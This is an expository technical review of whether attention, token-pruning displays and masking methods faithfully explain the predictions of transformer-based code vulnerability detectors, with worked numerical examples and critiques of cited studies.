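Other researchers had looked through highlighted code by hand and concluded that detectors often relied on irrelevant parts of it. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, wanted a measure that did not need a person to inspect each case. Their score, Detection Alignment, compares the relevance of each line to the model with the lines known to be flawed:

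DA = Σₗ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σₗ max(rₗ, gₗ)

Here rₗ is the relevance of line l on a scale from 0 to 1, and gₗ is 1 if the line is flawed and 0 if it is not. Suppose a function has five lines with relevances of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, and the flaw is on the fourth. The numerator is 0.4. The denominator is 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.8, so the score is 0.14. A perfect score of 1 requires full relevance on the flawed lines and none on the others.

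Pintore and colleagues trained three detectors (CodeBERT, CodeT5-Small and LineVul, which is built on CodeBERT) on each of three datasets and tested all nine versions on Big-Vul. They calculated relevance in four ways, using attention in the first layer, attention in the last layer and two attribution methods that trace the model's output back to its input. The table also gives the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds.

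| Training data | F1 on Big-Vul | Detection Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.40, 0.91 and 0.93 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Devign | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| PrimeVul | 0.17 and 0.29 (LineVul almost zero) | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without a flaw drive most of the predictions. The low scores alone are weak evidence for this because the measure is strict. If a detector gave the flawed line in a 20-line function a relevance of 1 and each of the others 0.4, it would rank the right line first by a wide margin but score only 0.12. Pintore and colleagues do not report the score for a random highlight. They also score every vulnerable function that a detector misses as 0, and they cut off 426 of about 1,050 vulnerable functions at 510 tokens, which may have removed some of the flaws from the input.

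The comparison between detectors is more informative, because all of them are scored with the same strict measure. LineVul and CodeT5 separate vulnerable from safe functions almost perfectly when trained on Big-Vul (F1 over 0.9) and very badly when trained on Devign (F1 about 0.1), yet their alignment is about the same in both cases. Greater reliance on the flawed lines therefore does not seem to explain the higher F1 score.

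Alignment could also be low because the relevance methods are wrong. A detector might rely on the flaw while the relevance method highlights something else. Pintore and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that attention scores in particular can be unreliable. Alignment was low under all four methods, which makes this explanation for the low scores less likely but doesn't rule it out. Signal-aware recall doesn't need a relevance method. It cuts the code down as far as possible without changing the detector's verdict, and credits the detection only if the flaw is still there.

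In one example from Pintore and colleagues, CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly labelled a function with a real `strcpy` flaw as vulnerable. The function joins parts of a file path, and its flawed line copies a name without checking its length. The model gave that line a relevance of only 0.35, less than it gave several other lines, including a call to `memcpy`, another copying function. Pintore and colleagues point out that `memcpy` appears 766 times in Devign's 10,018 vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36 of them, so the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. But they do not count how often `memcpy` appears in the safe functions, where it could be just as common.

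### A shortcut that a display would not show

The results on Big-Vul suggest another possible shortcut. Pintore and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.91 for LineVul, in line with earlier published results, but Steenhoek and colleagues obtained 0.39 with the same detector and the same dataset split. For CodeT5, the two groups report 0.93 and 0.40, although they may have used different sizes of the model.

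Steenhoek and colleagues had rewritten every program with a single space between tokens, so that all models would get the same input. The new layout almost never changes what a C program does, so a detector that followed buffer sizes should perform just as well. A plausible explanation is that vulnerable and safe functions in Big-Vul differ in their spacing and line breaks, and that some detectors learned to use this difference. Neither group tested this, and other details of the training may have contributed.

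If the explanation is right, a display of retained tokens would help little. A line through a blank space is hard to see, so a developer would look at the surviving names and calls instead. If the model relied on spacing, the `strcpy` line could be retained for every correct warning without contributing to any of them.

### When the evidence is something missing

The demonstration program is flawed because it lacks a length check. A display can only highlight code that exists, so it cannot highlight the missing check. If a model classifies code as vulnerable because it finds no sign of safety, the retained tokens may not show why.

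Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, argue that one language model works this way. They studied Gemma-2-2b, a general model with two billion parameters, without training it further for the task. They gave it 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul and examined its attention heads. They scored each head by comparing its attention on correctly classified functions of the two kinds:

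I = (m_vul − m_safe) + 0.5 × (H_safe − H_vul)

Here, m is the average of the largest attention weight, and H is the entropy, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly. A negative score means that the head's attention is more concentrated in safe code. The five highest-ranked heads all had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors" and suggest that they recognise patterns such as boundary checks, and that the model labels code vulnerable when they find no such patterns.

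Their own experiment does not fit this account well. They switched off one of the five heads, in the first layer, and tested the model on functions that it had previously classified correctly. If the head recognised safe code, the model should have missed more of the safe functions and kept flagging the vulnerable ones. Instead, it still recognised 95.1% of the safe functions but only 61.5% of the vulnerable ones. Disabling a head in the first layer can disrupt many later steps, so the result does not refute the account. But they do not report such a test for any of the other four heads.

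Function length could also explain the negative scores. Attention spread evenly over n tokens has an entropy of ln n, so tripling a function's length raises the entropy by about 1.1. If the vulnerable functions were three times as long as the safe ones, a head that always spread its attention evenly would score about −0.55 even if it did not detect vulnerabilities. Al Atiiq and colleagues do not report matching the two groups for length, but they do report that vulnerable functions activated between 25,000 and 220,000 units in a layer, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe functions. Counts that high must be summed over many token positions, which suggests that the vulnerable functions were longer.

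Other tests in the experiment give firmer evidence about which parts of the network the verdict depends on. Replacing the output of layer 11 with its average reduced the detection of vulnerable functions to 6.0%, and switching off 20 units in layer 7 reduced it to 50.6%. These results do not show which parts of the program the verdict depends on.

Al Atiiq and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could hide a flaw by adding irrelevant safety checks to the code. They did not try this, but it would be a good test of their theory. If adding these checks changed the model's verdict while the dangerous `strcpy` line stayed the same, the verdict would depend on more than that line, even if the retained tokens included little else.

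### Comparing the model with programmers

Another approach is to compare the code a model attends to with the code that programmers look at. Steenhoek and colleagues report that Paltenghi and colleagues did this for CodeGen, a transformer that writes code, and found that the model and developers attended to similar parts of a program.

Such a comparison can show that a model's attention is not arbitrary. It can also help a tool's designers judge whether a display is likely to match what users expect. But in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. The CodeGen result also may not carry over to a vulnerability detector, which is trained on different data for a different task.

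A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. Programmers skip what they already know and return to what confuses them, while a transformer processes every token in parallel. A model could attend heavily to a semicolon because the vector at that position contains information from the rest of the line. Its attention would look nothing like a programmer's, but the model might still be using the right information.

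Even if the retained tokens perfectly match the `strcpy` line, they don't show how the model uses it. A programmer who stops at `strcpy(buffer, argv[1]);` will usually look up the size of `buffer` and search for a length check. A model that has learned to react to the word `strcpy` can attend to the same line without using the buffer's size or checking for a length check.

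## Can a removed token still drive the prediction?

A removed token can still determine the label, because a pruned model discards a token only after copying some of its content to other positions. In Kim and colleagues' Learned Token Pruning, each layer updates the vectors before applying its mask. A token that scores below the threshold is therefore fully processed by the layer that removes it and is absent only from later layers.

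The attention weights that determine a token's score also determine how much of its content moves to other positions. The formula for these weights never gives exactly zero, so by the time a layer removes a token, every position that can attend to it has received at least a trace of its content.

### How `argv` can decide the label after its removal

In the four-token example, a threshold of 0.18 removes `argv`, which holds the text the user typed. To track that content, we can give each position a number that represents "comes from the user". It starts at 1 for `argv` and 0 for the other tokens. For each position, the layer computes the attention-weighted average of these numbers and adds it to the position's old number, a step called a residual connection. Since only `argv` starts above 0, each average equals that position's attention weight on `argv`.

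| Position | Before the layer | Attention weight on `argv` | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `buffer` | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `argv` | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| `;` | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The layer now removes `argv`. Suppose the model outputs "vulnerable" if any remaining number is above 0.05. All three are, so it flags the line. If we replace `argv` with a fixed string that the programmer wrote, which has the number 0, and leave the attention weights unchanged, every number becomes 0 and the model outputs "not vulnerable". The scores don't change, so both displays keep `strcpy`, `buffer` and the semicolon, even though the label depends entirely on the token they strike out.

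The trace remains after a second layer. If that layer divides its attention among the three remaining tokens in the same proportions as before, their numbers rise to about 0.23, 0.23 and 0.38. The semicolon has the highest score, 0.47, and a threshold of 0.35 would remove the other two tokens. The developer would then see only a semicolon, although the model still flagged the line because of `argv`. Real models rescale their vectors in every layer, so the rise itself means little, but no later step deletes what a removed token has already contributed.

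These numbers are invented, and a trained model may not use the content of removed tokens this way. But the example proves that pruning allows it, so we can't infer from a strikethrough alone that a token did not matter.

### What reaches the classification token

The model computes the label from the CLS vector, so a removed token can influence the label directly if CLS attends to it before its removal. This can happen even when the token's score is low, because the score averages the attention from all positions and heads, and CLS is only one position.

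Suppose a model with 12 heads processes a function of 1,000 tokens. If CLS gives one token half of its attention in one head, this adds 0.5 / (12 × 1,000), or about 0.00004, to that token's score. If the threshold rises linearly to 0.01 over 12 layers, it is about 0.0008 in layer 1, 20 times the amount added. If the other positions give the token little attention, the layer will remove it just after copying a large part of it into the vector that determines the label.

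SparseCoder's sliding windows let most tokens attend only to near neighbours, but CLS is exempt from them, so a token's content can reach CLS in layer 1 and, through it, any other position in layer 2. Stacking the windows also spreads content further with each layer, which Yang and colleagues present as a strength of the design.

Another problem with their display is that it uses the mask from layer 12, which is applied after the last round of attention. If the classifier reads only the CLS vector, removing an ordinary token at that point cannot change the label. A token removed only at layer 12 has contributed to the prediction through the same steps as the tokens that were kept.

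Learning the last threshold would not train it to separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. As long as CLS is kept, the task error does not depend on which ordinary tokens layer 12 removes. Only the penalty for keeping tokens would affect the threshold, and it would push the threshold up.

### How much content moves between positions

Goyal and colleagues measured this mixing, which they call diffusion of information, in BERT on English text. They trained the model to classify film reviews, then computed the label from other positions in the last layer instead of from CLS. Accuracy was 92.43% with CLS and only 1.2 percentage points lower, on average, with another position. A vector that began as the embedding of an ordinary word therefore held nearly all the information the classifier needed.

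Goyal and colleagues also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between the vectors for a review rose from layer to layer. This is weaker evidence that content spreads. They padded each review to 64 positions, and Kim and colleagues report an average length of 26, so many of the compared vectors probably belonged to padding. Vectors can also become similar because they share a general summary of the sentence, without preserving what each word contributed.

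Goyal and colleagues explain why pruning does so little harm by the diffusion of information between vectors. In their two example sentences, only two of 12 vectors remain after the last layer. They acknowledge that the later layers seem to remove relevant words, but say the remaining vectors have captured the information. This is a good defence of the method's accuracy, but it undermines the claim that the words a display shows as removed are irrelevant. If pruning preserves accuracy because the surviving vectors contain the content of removed words, those words may still affect the label.

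Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much each input token contributes to each hidden vector. They ran BERT on 408 examples from a dataset of paraphrases, with 58 tokens per example on average. For every hidden vector, they calculated how strongly it would respond to a small change in each input token, and expressed the results as shares of the total:

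cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Here xᵢ is the input vector of token i, eⱼ is the hidden vector at position j after a given layer, and ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ measures how strongly eⱼ responds to a small change in xᵢ.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

With 58 tokens, equal shares would be 1.7% each, so a token still contributes far more than average to its own position. But after the last layer, the other tokens together account for about nine tenths of the measured contribution. Most of their share comes from nearby tokens, although distant tokens contribute more in later layers. If a code model behaves similarly, a surviving vector labelled `strcpy` also depends on `buffer`, `argv` and the surrounding lines, even if the display marks them as removed.

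From the second layer onward, the importance scores therefore rank positions that each contain a mixture of information from different tokens. A high score for the `strcpy` position in layer 8 could reflect information from other tokens.

Brunner and colleagues also found evidence that hidden vectors retain the identity of their original tokens. They trained a linear map to turn each hidden vector back into an input vector, then picked the token in the same example whose input vector was closest. This recovered the right token 93% of the time, even after the last layer, so there is some basis for labeling a surviving vector with its original token in a display.

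The two findings are compatible. Suppose a vector has two numbers, one that identifies `strcpy` and one that holds the 0.1 from `argv`. A map that uses only the first number will always recover `strcpy`, while the model can still use the second to compute the label. Recovering a token's identity shows that its vector still contains that token, but the vector may also contain other information.

These results date from 2019 and 2020, and neither comes from a code model. The shares in the table measure sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as how much content a vector holds or whether the model uses that content. The results make it likely that a token's content remains after the token is removed, but a developer can't use them to determine whether `argv` mattered in a particular function.

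The accuracy of a pruned code model cannot establish whether a removed token still drives the prediction. ALPINE performs almost as well when it discards removed tokens completely, but those tokens may have been irrelevant, or earlier layers may already have copied their useful information into other tokens.

### When a strikethrough does mean no influence

A struck-through token is guaranteed to have had no influence on the prediction if it was removed before the first layer, so that attention never copied its content, and if the choice of which tokens to keep passed on no information about the removed ones.

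The second condition matters because the selector, the program that chooses which tokens to keep, may process the whole function even if the model does not. Suppose someone edits a removed token. If the selector still keeps the same tokens, the model receives the same input and must give the same label. But the edit may lead the selector to keep different tokens, which can change the label even though the model never processed the edited token. This happens in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the review of a film about Iran.

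Simple truncation meets both conditions. SparseCoder cuts each function at 1,024 tokens before the first layer, and the cut depends only on position. Roughly 5% of functions are longer, and the code after that point cannot affect their predicted label. Deleting all comments before tokenising likewise prevents their wording from affecting the label, because every comment is removed regardless of content.

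However, fixed rules like these cannot identify which tokens matter in a particular function. A selector that adapts to the code has to process it first, so its choice of tokens can reveal information from that processing.

### When the choice of tokens gives away the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this problem with images of handwritten digits. It uses L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector processes the whole image and chooses which pixels to pass on, and a predictor names the digit from those pixels alone. When the selector could pass on only one pixel, the predictor was right 96.0% of the time.

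One pixel cannot show what a digit looks like. The selector itself recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's location, using a code the predictor had learned during their joint training. Jethani and colleagues call this encoding the prediction in the explanation.

Encoding would be even easier in vulnerability detection, which has only two labels. A selector could keep the opening brace of every function it classified as vulnerable and the closing brace of every function it classified as safe. The predictor would then be as accurate as the selector, and the explanation shown would be a brace. The other tokens would seem to have had no influence, because the predictor never received them.

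The training objective can reward this behaviour. Jethani and colleagues consider methods that train a selector and predictor together to predict correctly from few features, such as pixels or tokens. They prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are no more labels than features, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. A longer explanation would score worse, even if it were relevant, because the objective penalises length.

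Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise definition. Let v be the positions that the selector keeps and a the tokens at those positions. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(label | tokens a at positions v, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(label | tokens a at positions v)

If half of all functions are vulnerable and every function has an opening brace, a function with a brace has a 50% chance of being vulnerable. If the selector keeps the brace only in vulnerable functions, a function whose brace was kept has a 100% chance. The difference comes entirely from code that the display leaves out. When the two probabilities are equal, all the information in the explanation comes from the kept tokens themselves. Puli and colleagues describe this property as "what you see is what you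 get".

An explanation can also be encoding when the tokens it keeps are relevant. For example, a function might copy text without a limit if `mode` is 1 and with a limit otherwise. A selector might keep only the `strcpy` line because `mode` is 1. That line is part of the reason for the warning, but a developer would not learn from it that the warning depends on `mode`.

Puli and colleagues use a simple example with three coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time. If c is 0, the label matches b 90% of the time. The explanation shows a in the first case and b in the second, and never shows c. Knowing only that a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is

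0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

because half of the time the label depends on b instead. But if the selector chose to show a, then c must be 1, and the probability is 0.9. The explanation appears to show that a predicts the label well, although part of its predictive power comes from c.

The researchers found the same pattern in explanations written by Llama 3, a general language model. They gave it short texts that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. A second sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. They then asked the model to judge the film review as positive or negative and to list all the words it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied.

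Training a new predictor on the selected tokens does not work as a check for encoding, because the predictor can learn the selector's encoding. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluator called EVAL-X on random selections, so it has no encoding to learn. EVAL-X estimates how well the selected tokens themselves predict the label.

But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that encoded explanations can score well on this test too. The researchers chose words by how strongly each was associated with the label a model had already predicted, without examining how the model used them. With ten tokens per film review, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, above the cut-off for identifying encoding.

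Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the gap between the two probabilities in their definition. They prove that with a large enough penalty, any explanation without encoding scores higher than any with it. In practice, trained models estimate the probabilities, and their errors can produce a wrong ranking.

### Does pruning leave room for encoding?

Like the methods that Jethani and colleagues criticise, Learned Token Pruning penalises keeping tokens and jointly trains the weights that rank tokens and those that compute the label. The later layers can therefore adapt to the tokens that the earlier layers tend to keep.

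The choice of which tokens survive could therefore encode information about the function. The early layers could detect a risky function and shift their attention so that its opening brace survives, and the later layers could learn to associate a surviving brace with a flaw. The attention weights could encode this information, unlike the thresholds, which are the same 12 numbers for every function.

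A pruned model has less need for such a code than the model in the digit experiment, where the predictor received one pixel and that pixel's location was the only practical way to pass on the answer. In a pruned model the size of standard BERT, each surviving vector has 768 numbers that can hold content from removed tokens. For a developer, the effect is much the same, because a struck-out token influences the label and the display does not show it.

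Joint training may even favor copying a token's content into other vectors before removing the token. Removing tokens early lowers the penalty, and preserving their content in the surviving vectors lowers the prediction error. The final round of training, in which the weights adjust to the missing tokens, also favors this copying. A pruned model may therefore mix its tokens more than the ordinary BERT that Brunner and colleagues studied. This is a prediction from the training objective, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report testing it.

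### Showing when each token was removed

A simple improvement would be to show the layer at which the model removed each token, perhaps with darker shading for later removals. Readers could then distinguish a token removed after one round of attention from one removed at the last layer, after all twelve. The model already computes each token's removal layer.

A token removed early can still strongly influence the prediction. In the example, `argv` decides the label even though the first layer removes it. Measurements by Brunner and colleagues also suggest that much of the mixing between tokens happens in the first layer. The median share that a token contributes to its own vector falls from 100% to 30.6% in that layer, and by only another 20 percentage points over the next eleven. A token removed after layer 1 may therefore have already passed much of its information to other tokens. It may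 also be removed early simply because the function is long.

A display could instead show which tokens contributed to each surviving vector, using the shares that Brunner and colleagues calculate. For the surviving `strcpy` vector, it might show that `argv` contributed a third. This would correct the impression that struck-out tokens are gone, but it would not show whether the classifier used their content.

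### Masking the input and running the model again

DiffMask addresses the problem by hiding tokens before the first layer. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues developed it in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) to explain an already trained model without changing its weights.

The model first processes the full input. A small added network uses the hidden vectors up to a chosen layer to decide which input tokens to hide. It then replaces each hidden token's input vector:

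x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b

Here xᵢ is the original input vector, and zᵢ is 1 for a token to keep and 0 for one to hide. The replacement b is a learned vector meant to act as a neutral filler. The model then processes the masked input from the beginning. The small network is trained to hide as many tokens as possible while keeping the new output close to the original.

In the second run, the model computes its output without the hidden tokens, so no earlier layer can have copied their content. In the four-token example, hiding `argv` would change the label to "not vulnerable", so DiffMask would have to keep `argv`. A display based on DiffMask would show `argv`, which the pruning display strikes out.

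De Cao and colleagues also used a version that hides hidden vectors instead of input tokens. On a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they could hide 46.3% of the input tokens or 67.6% of the hidden vectors without lowering the model's F1 score. The percentages likely differ because the model no longer needs a hidden vector once other vectors have its content, even if it needed the original token.

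The model did not need CLS or the separator token, which marks the end of the text, as inputs, but their hidden vectors were the most important. In the top layers, it needed almost no other hidden vectors. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the separator collects information from the rest of the sentence.

This is the strongest evidence here against reading a display of retained tokens as a list of important tokens. The display shows which hidden vectors pruning kept, and in this model the most important vectors belonged to tokens the model did not need as inputs. If a code model worked the same way, an accurate display of the important vectors in its last layers might contain almost no code.

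DiffMask also reduces a problem that De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. They trained a small model to decide whether a sequence contained more 8s than 1s. A search for the fewest digits that preserved the answer always ended with a single digit, because one 8 and no 1s is enough for "more 8s". But the model had counted all the 8s and 1s in the original sequence. So removing a token without changing the answer does not show that the model ignored it.

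DiffMask avoids this by learning one rule from the whole dataset and basing it on the model's hidden vectors. When it could use only the input vectors, it kept every digit, because the model had not yet combined the digits with the question. When it could use the next layer, it kept all the 8s and 1s and hid the rest. The researchers knew how this small model worked, so they could check the importance that each method assigned to its hidden vectors. DiffMask's average error was 0.00, while the errors of four other methods ranged from 0.18 to 0.27.

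Encoding is a smaller risk for DiffMask than for L2X, even though DiffMask's small network also has access to the tokens it hides. The model under study was not trained with that network, so it has not learned a code. In the example with three coin flips, hiding c would usually lower the model's confidence from 0.9 to about 0.7, so DiffMask would have to keep c to preserve the output. However, Jethani and colleagues warn that a model can behave unpredictably on masked inputs unlike its training data. A particular pattern of filler vectors might produce the original label for reasons unrelated to the remaining tokens.

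Using DiffMask with SparseCoder would require training the small network and running the detector a second time for each explanation. The second run would cancel some of the speed gained from pruning, but only for functions the detector flags. De Cao and colleagues tested the method on English text, so someone would also have to test it on code.

Even an accurate mask would not fully establish that the hidden tokens are irrelevant to the prediction. DiffMask shows that the label stays the same when neutral filler replaces those tokens. A developer may want to know whether the label would change if a length check replaced them, which can't be determined by testing with filler.

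## Does the attention a token receives measure its influence?

A display of retained tokens can also include tokens that had no effect on the prediction. Most pruning methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention. Attention determines how much of a token's vector a layer copies to other positions, but not whether that vector contains anything the model uses.

### The top score with almost nothing to pass on

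In the attention formula, zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, what token j adds to position i depends on both its weight aᵢⱼ and its transformed hidden vector vⱼ. The importance score uses only the weights. Saad and Sharma (2023) point out in *Naturalness of Attention* that a token can have a high weight and a transformed vector with a length close to zero.

In the four-token example, the semicolon receives the most attention. The table adds invented lengths for the transformed vectors.

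| Token | Attention received | Length of v | Attention × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| `buffer` | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| `argv` | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| `;` | 1.6 | 0.01 | 0.016 |

The layer passes on more from `argv` than from any other token and almost nothing from the semicolon, but a threshold of 0.18 keeps the semicolon and removes `argv`.

The semicolon does reduce what the other tokens contribute, because the weights in a row sum to 1. In the `strcpy` row it takes 0.3, and without it the weight on `buffer` would rise from 0.2 to about 0.29. But any token with the same weight and an equally empty vector would have the same effect. The semicolon's position may also become useful in later layers by collecting content from other tokens, but that would not make the semicolon itself matter.

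### Evidence that high scores go with influence

The example shows that this can happen but not how often. Goyal and colleagues tested PoWER-BERT's score directly. They ran an unpruned BERT on film reviews and recorded its labels. Then they removed only the vector with the kth highest score in one layer and recorded the labels again. They repeated this for every rank k from 1 to 128 in every layer.

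They compared the two sets of labels using mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one set from the other. It is 0 if the sets are unrelated. When both labels are equally common, it is ln 2 (about 0.69) if the sets always match, about 0.64 if they match 99% of the time, and about 0.37 if they match 90% of the time. Removing a high-scoring vector reduced the mutual information more than removing a low-scoring one, and in later layers the effect faded faster down the ranking.

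Goyal and colleagues changed the computation and observed the result, which is good evidence. But they padded the reviews to 128 positions, and the average review has only about 26 tokens. Most of the low-ranked vectors were therefore probably padding, which should have little influence under any sensible score. They also don't mention excluding CLS from removal. The classifier reads that vector, so removing it would disturb the labels whatever the score measures. And mutual information describes a whole dataset, so the test can't show how well the score ranks the tokens of any one input.

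The best evidence for source code comes from *AutoFocus* (Bui, Yu and Jiang, 2019). They trained a neural network to recognise which of ten sorting algorithms a Java program implements. They used 1,023 programs, about 70% of them for training, and the network classified 85% of the 200 test programs correctly. For each test program, they deleted statements one at a time, measured how the network's confidence in the correct algorithm changed, and compared these changes with the attention on each statement.

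The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The standard deviation was 0.26, so the correlation varied a lot between programs. If the correlations followed a bell curve, about one program in six would have a correlation below 0.39.

### Why the result does not carry over to SparseCoder

The network in AutoFocus is not a transformer. It represents a program as a graph, in which each node is a piece of the program's syntax, and each node exchanges information with its neighbours for a few steps. A single attention layer then gives every node a weight αᵢ and adds up the nodes' vectors:

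y = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The classifier computes the label from y, so a node's weight directly controls how much of its vector reaches the classifier. No later layer changes the result.

In a transformer, the closest equivalent is the CLS row of the last layer. The pruning score adds up all the rows, so it mostly measures how much the other positions attend to a token. The vectors at those positions then pass through up to 11 more layers, which may not use the information taken from the token. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that for classification, the tokens CLS attends to may matter more than those that receive attention from the whole input.

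A theoretical result helps explain why attention is more likely to reflect influence in a model with a single attention layer. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) analyse a one-layer model in which only CLS attends to the other tokens and a linear classifier reads the result. They prove that training leads the attention to select the tokens that predict the label. This selection helps the classifier, because attending to an uninformative token dilutes the only vector it receives. In a 12-layer model, attention in the early layers can serve many other purposes, such as matching a bracket with its partner.

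The correlation in AutoFocus may also partly reflect statement size. Bui and colleagues score a statement by adding up the attention on everything inside it, and deleting a statement also deletes any statements nested within it. A loop that contains most of a sorting algorithm would therefore tend to get a high attention score, and deleting it would remove most of the program. The two measures would be correlated even if attention were spread evenly over the nodes. Bui and colleagues do not report correcting for statement size.

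It is also unclear whether the correlation distinguishes statements that support the prediction from statements that count against it. Bui and colleagues define the change as the new confidence minus the original, so it is negative when deleting a statement lowers the confidence. Yet they treat higher values as a sign of importance. They may have reversed the sign or used the absolute size of the change. If they used the absolute size, a statement that counted against the correct algorithm would look as important as one that counted for it.

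### The dispute over attention as explanation

NLP researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention on a range of language tasks and concluded that it largely does not. Attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output responds to a small change in each input. Very different weights could also produce equivalent predictions. If a model gives the same answer whether it attends to "disappointed" or to "the", its attention to "disappointed" seems a poor explanation of that answer.

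Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests:

- *Equal weights:* replace the learned weights with equal ones. If accuracy doesn't fall, the task does not need attention, so it is a poor test of attention as an explanation.
- *Repeated training:* train the model several times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway.
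- *Frozen weights:* fix the weights from a trained model and test how useful they are in a simpler one.
- *Adversarial training:* train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention, instead of changing the weights of a finished model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter could still find misleading weights, but those weights did badly in the simpler model. The original weights therefore contained information about the words that the alternatives did not. They conclude that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation, which is a weaker claim than that attention is a faithful explanation.

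Wiegreffe and Pinter tested recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, so their results are hard to apply to a 12-layer transformer. But *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a question that applies to any model: why measure the importance of input tokens with attention instead of methods designed for that purpose? For SparseCoder, using attention requires no extra computation because the model has already calculated it. Attention also determines which tokens the model prunes, so it is the right quantity for explaining the pruning. Neither is a reason to think that attention measures a token's influence on the label.

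Developers still display attention despite the dispute. *TokenScope* (2026) describes a tool for inspecting language models that generate code. The tool extracts the attention between code entities and shows it as a heatmap for each attention head.

### Weights that cannot affect the output

Brunner and colleagues proved that in a transformer, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Suppose one head attends to three tokens whose transformed vectors are single numbers: 1 for `strcpy`, 2 for `buffer` and 3 for `argv`. Two sets of weights give the same average:

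0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2

0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2

The rest of the model receives a 2 in both cases. But if every position used the same weights, a threshold of 0.3 would keep only `buffer` in the first case and only `strcpy` and `argv` in the second. Layers that pass on identical vectors could therefore produce opposite displays.

Different attention weights can produce the same output because there are more weights than numbers in the output. In BERT and CodeBERT, each head's transformed vectors have 64 numbers, so for inputs longer than 65 tokens, the weights can always change in some way without affecting the output, even if they must stay positive and sum to 1. In a function of 1,000 tokens, each row of weights can vary in at least 935 independent directions without changing the output. SparseCoder's sliding windows reduce the problem by limiting the number of weights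 in most rows, but CLS still attends to the whole function.

Brunner and colleagues therefore split the weights into a part that cannot affect the output and a part that can, which they call effective attention:

A⊥ = A − (the projection of A onto the directions that have no effect)

In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14 on `strcpy`, 0.29 on `buffer` and 0.43 on `argv`. In the first set, raw attention is highest on `buffer`, but effective attention is highest on `argv`.

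On Wikipedia text, raw and effective attention were identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and became less alike as inputs grew longer. Raw attention peaked on the separator token in BERT's middle layers and on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. Both peaks disappeared in effective attention, though full stops and commas still generally received more of it than CLS or the separator. A pruning score that adds up raw weights would treat the tokens at both peaks as important.

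Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that effective attention is hard to interpret because its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. They propose a variant, efficient attention, whose weights sum to 1. These weights can still be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove that they never are. With the three tokens above and raw weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, their method gives about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

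Their experiments provide stronger evidence for attention. When two sets of weights looked very different but led to the same predictions, their efficient attention was the same. Replacing one efficient attention with another changed the predictions. This suggests that attention does help cause the prediction once the irrelevant part is removed. But pruning methods do not remove that part before they rank the tokens, so even this evidence does not support the score that SparseCoder uses.

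### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention whatever the input means. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, and putting that weight on a token that contributes little to the head's output does the least harm.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports sinks across many kinds of transformer. In BERT-style models, they are mainly the CLS and separator tokens. In language models that generate text, they include the first tokens, strong delimiters and words with little meaning. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that in one translation model, whether a token is a sink depends on its type, not its position. The sinks were the tag that identifies the language and punctuation marks, and marks that occurred more often received more attention. The paper recommends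 filtering out sinks because they distort any analysis that uses attention weights as input.

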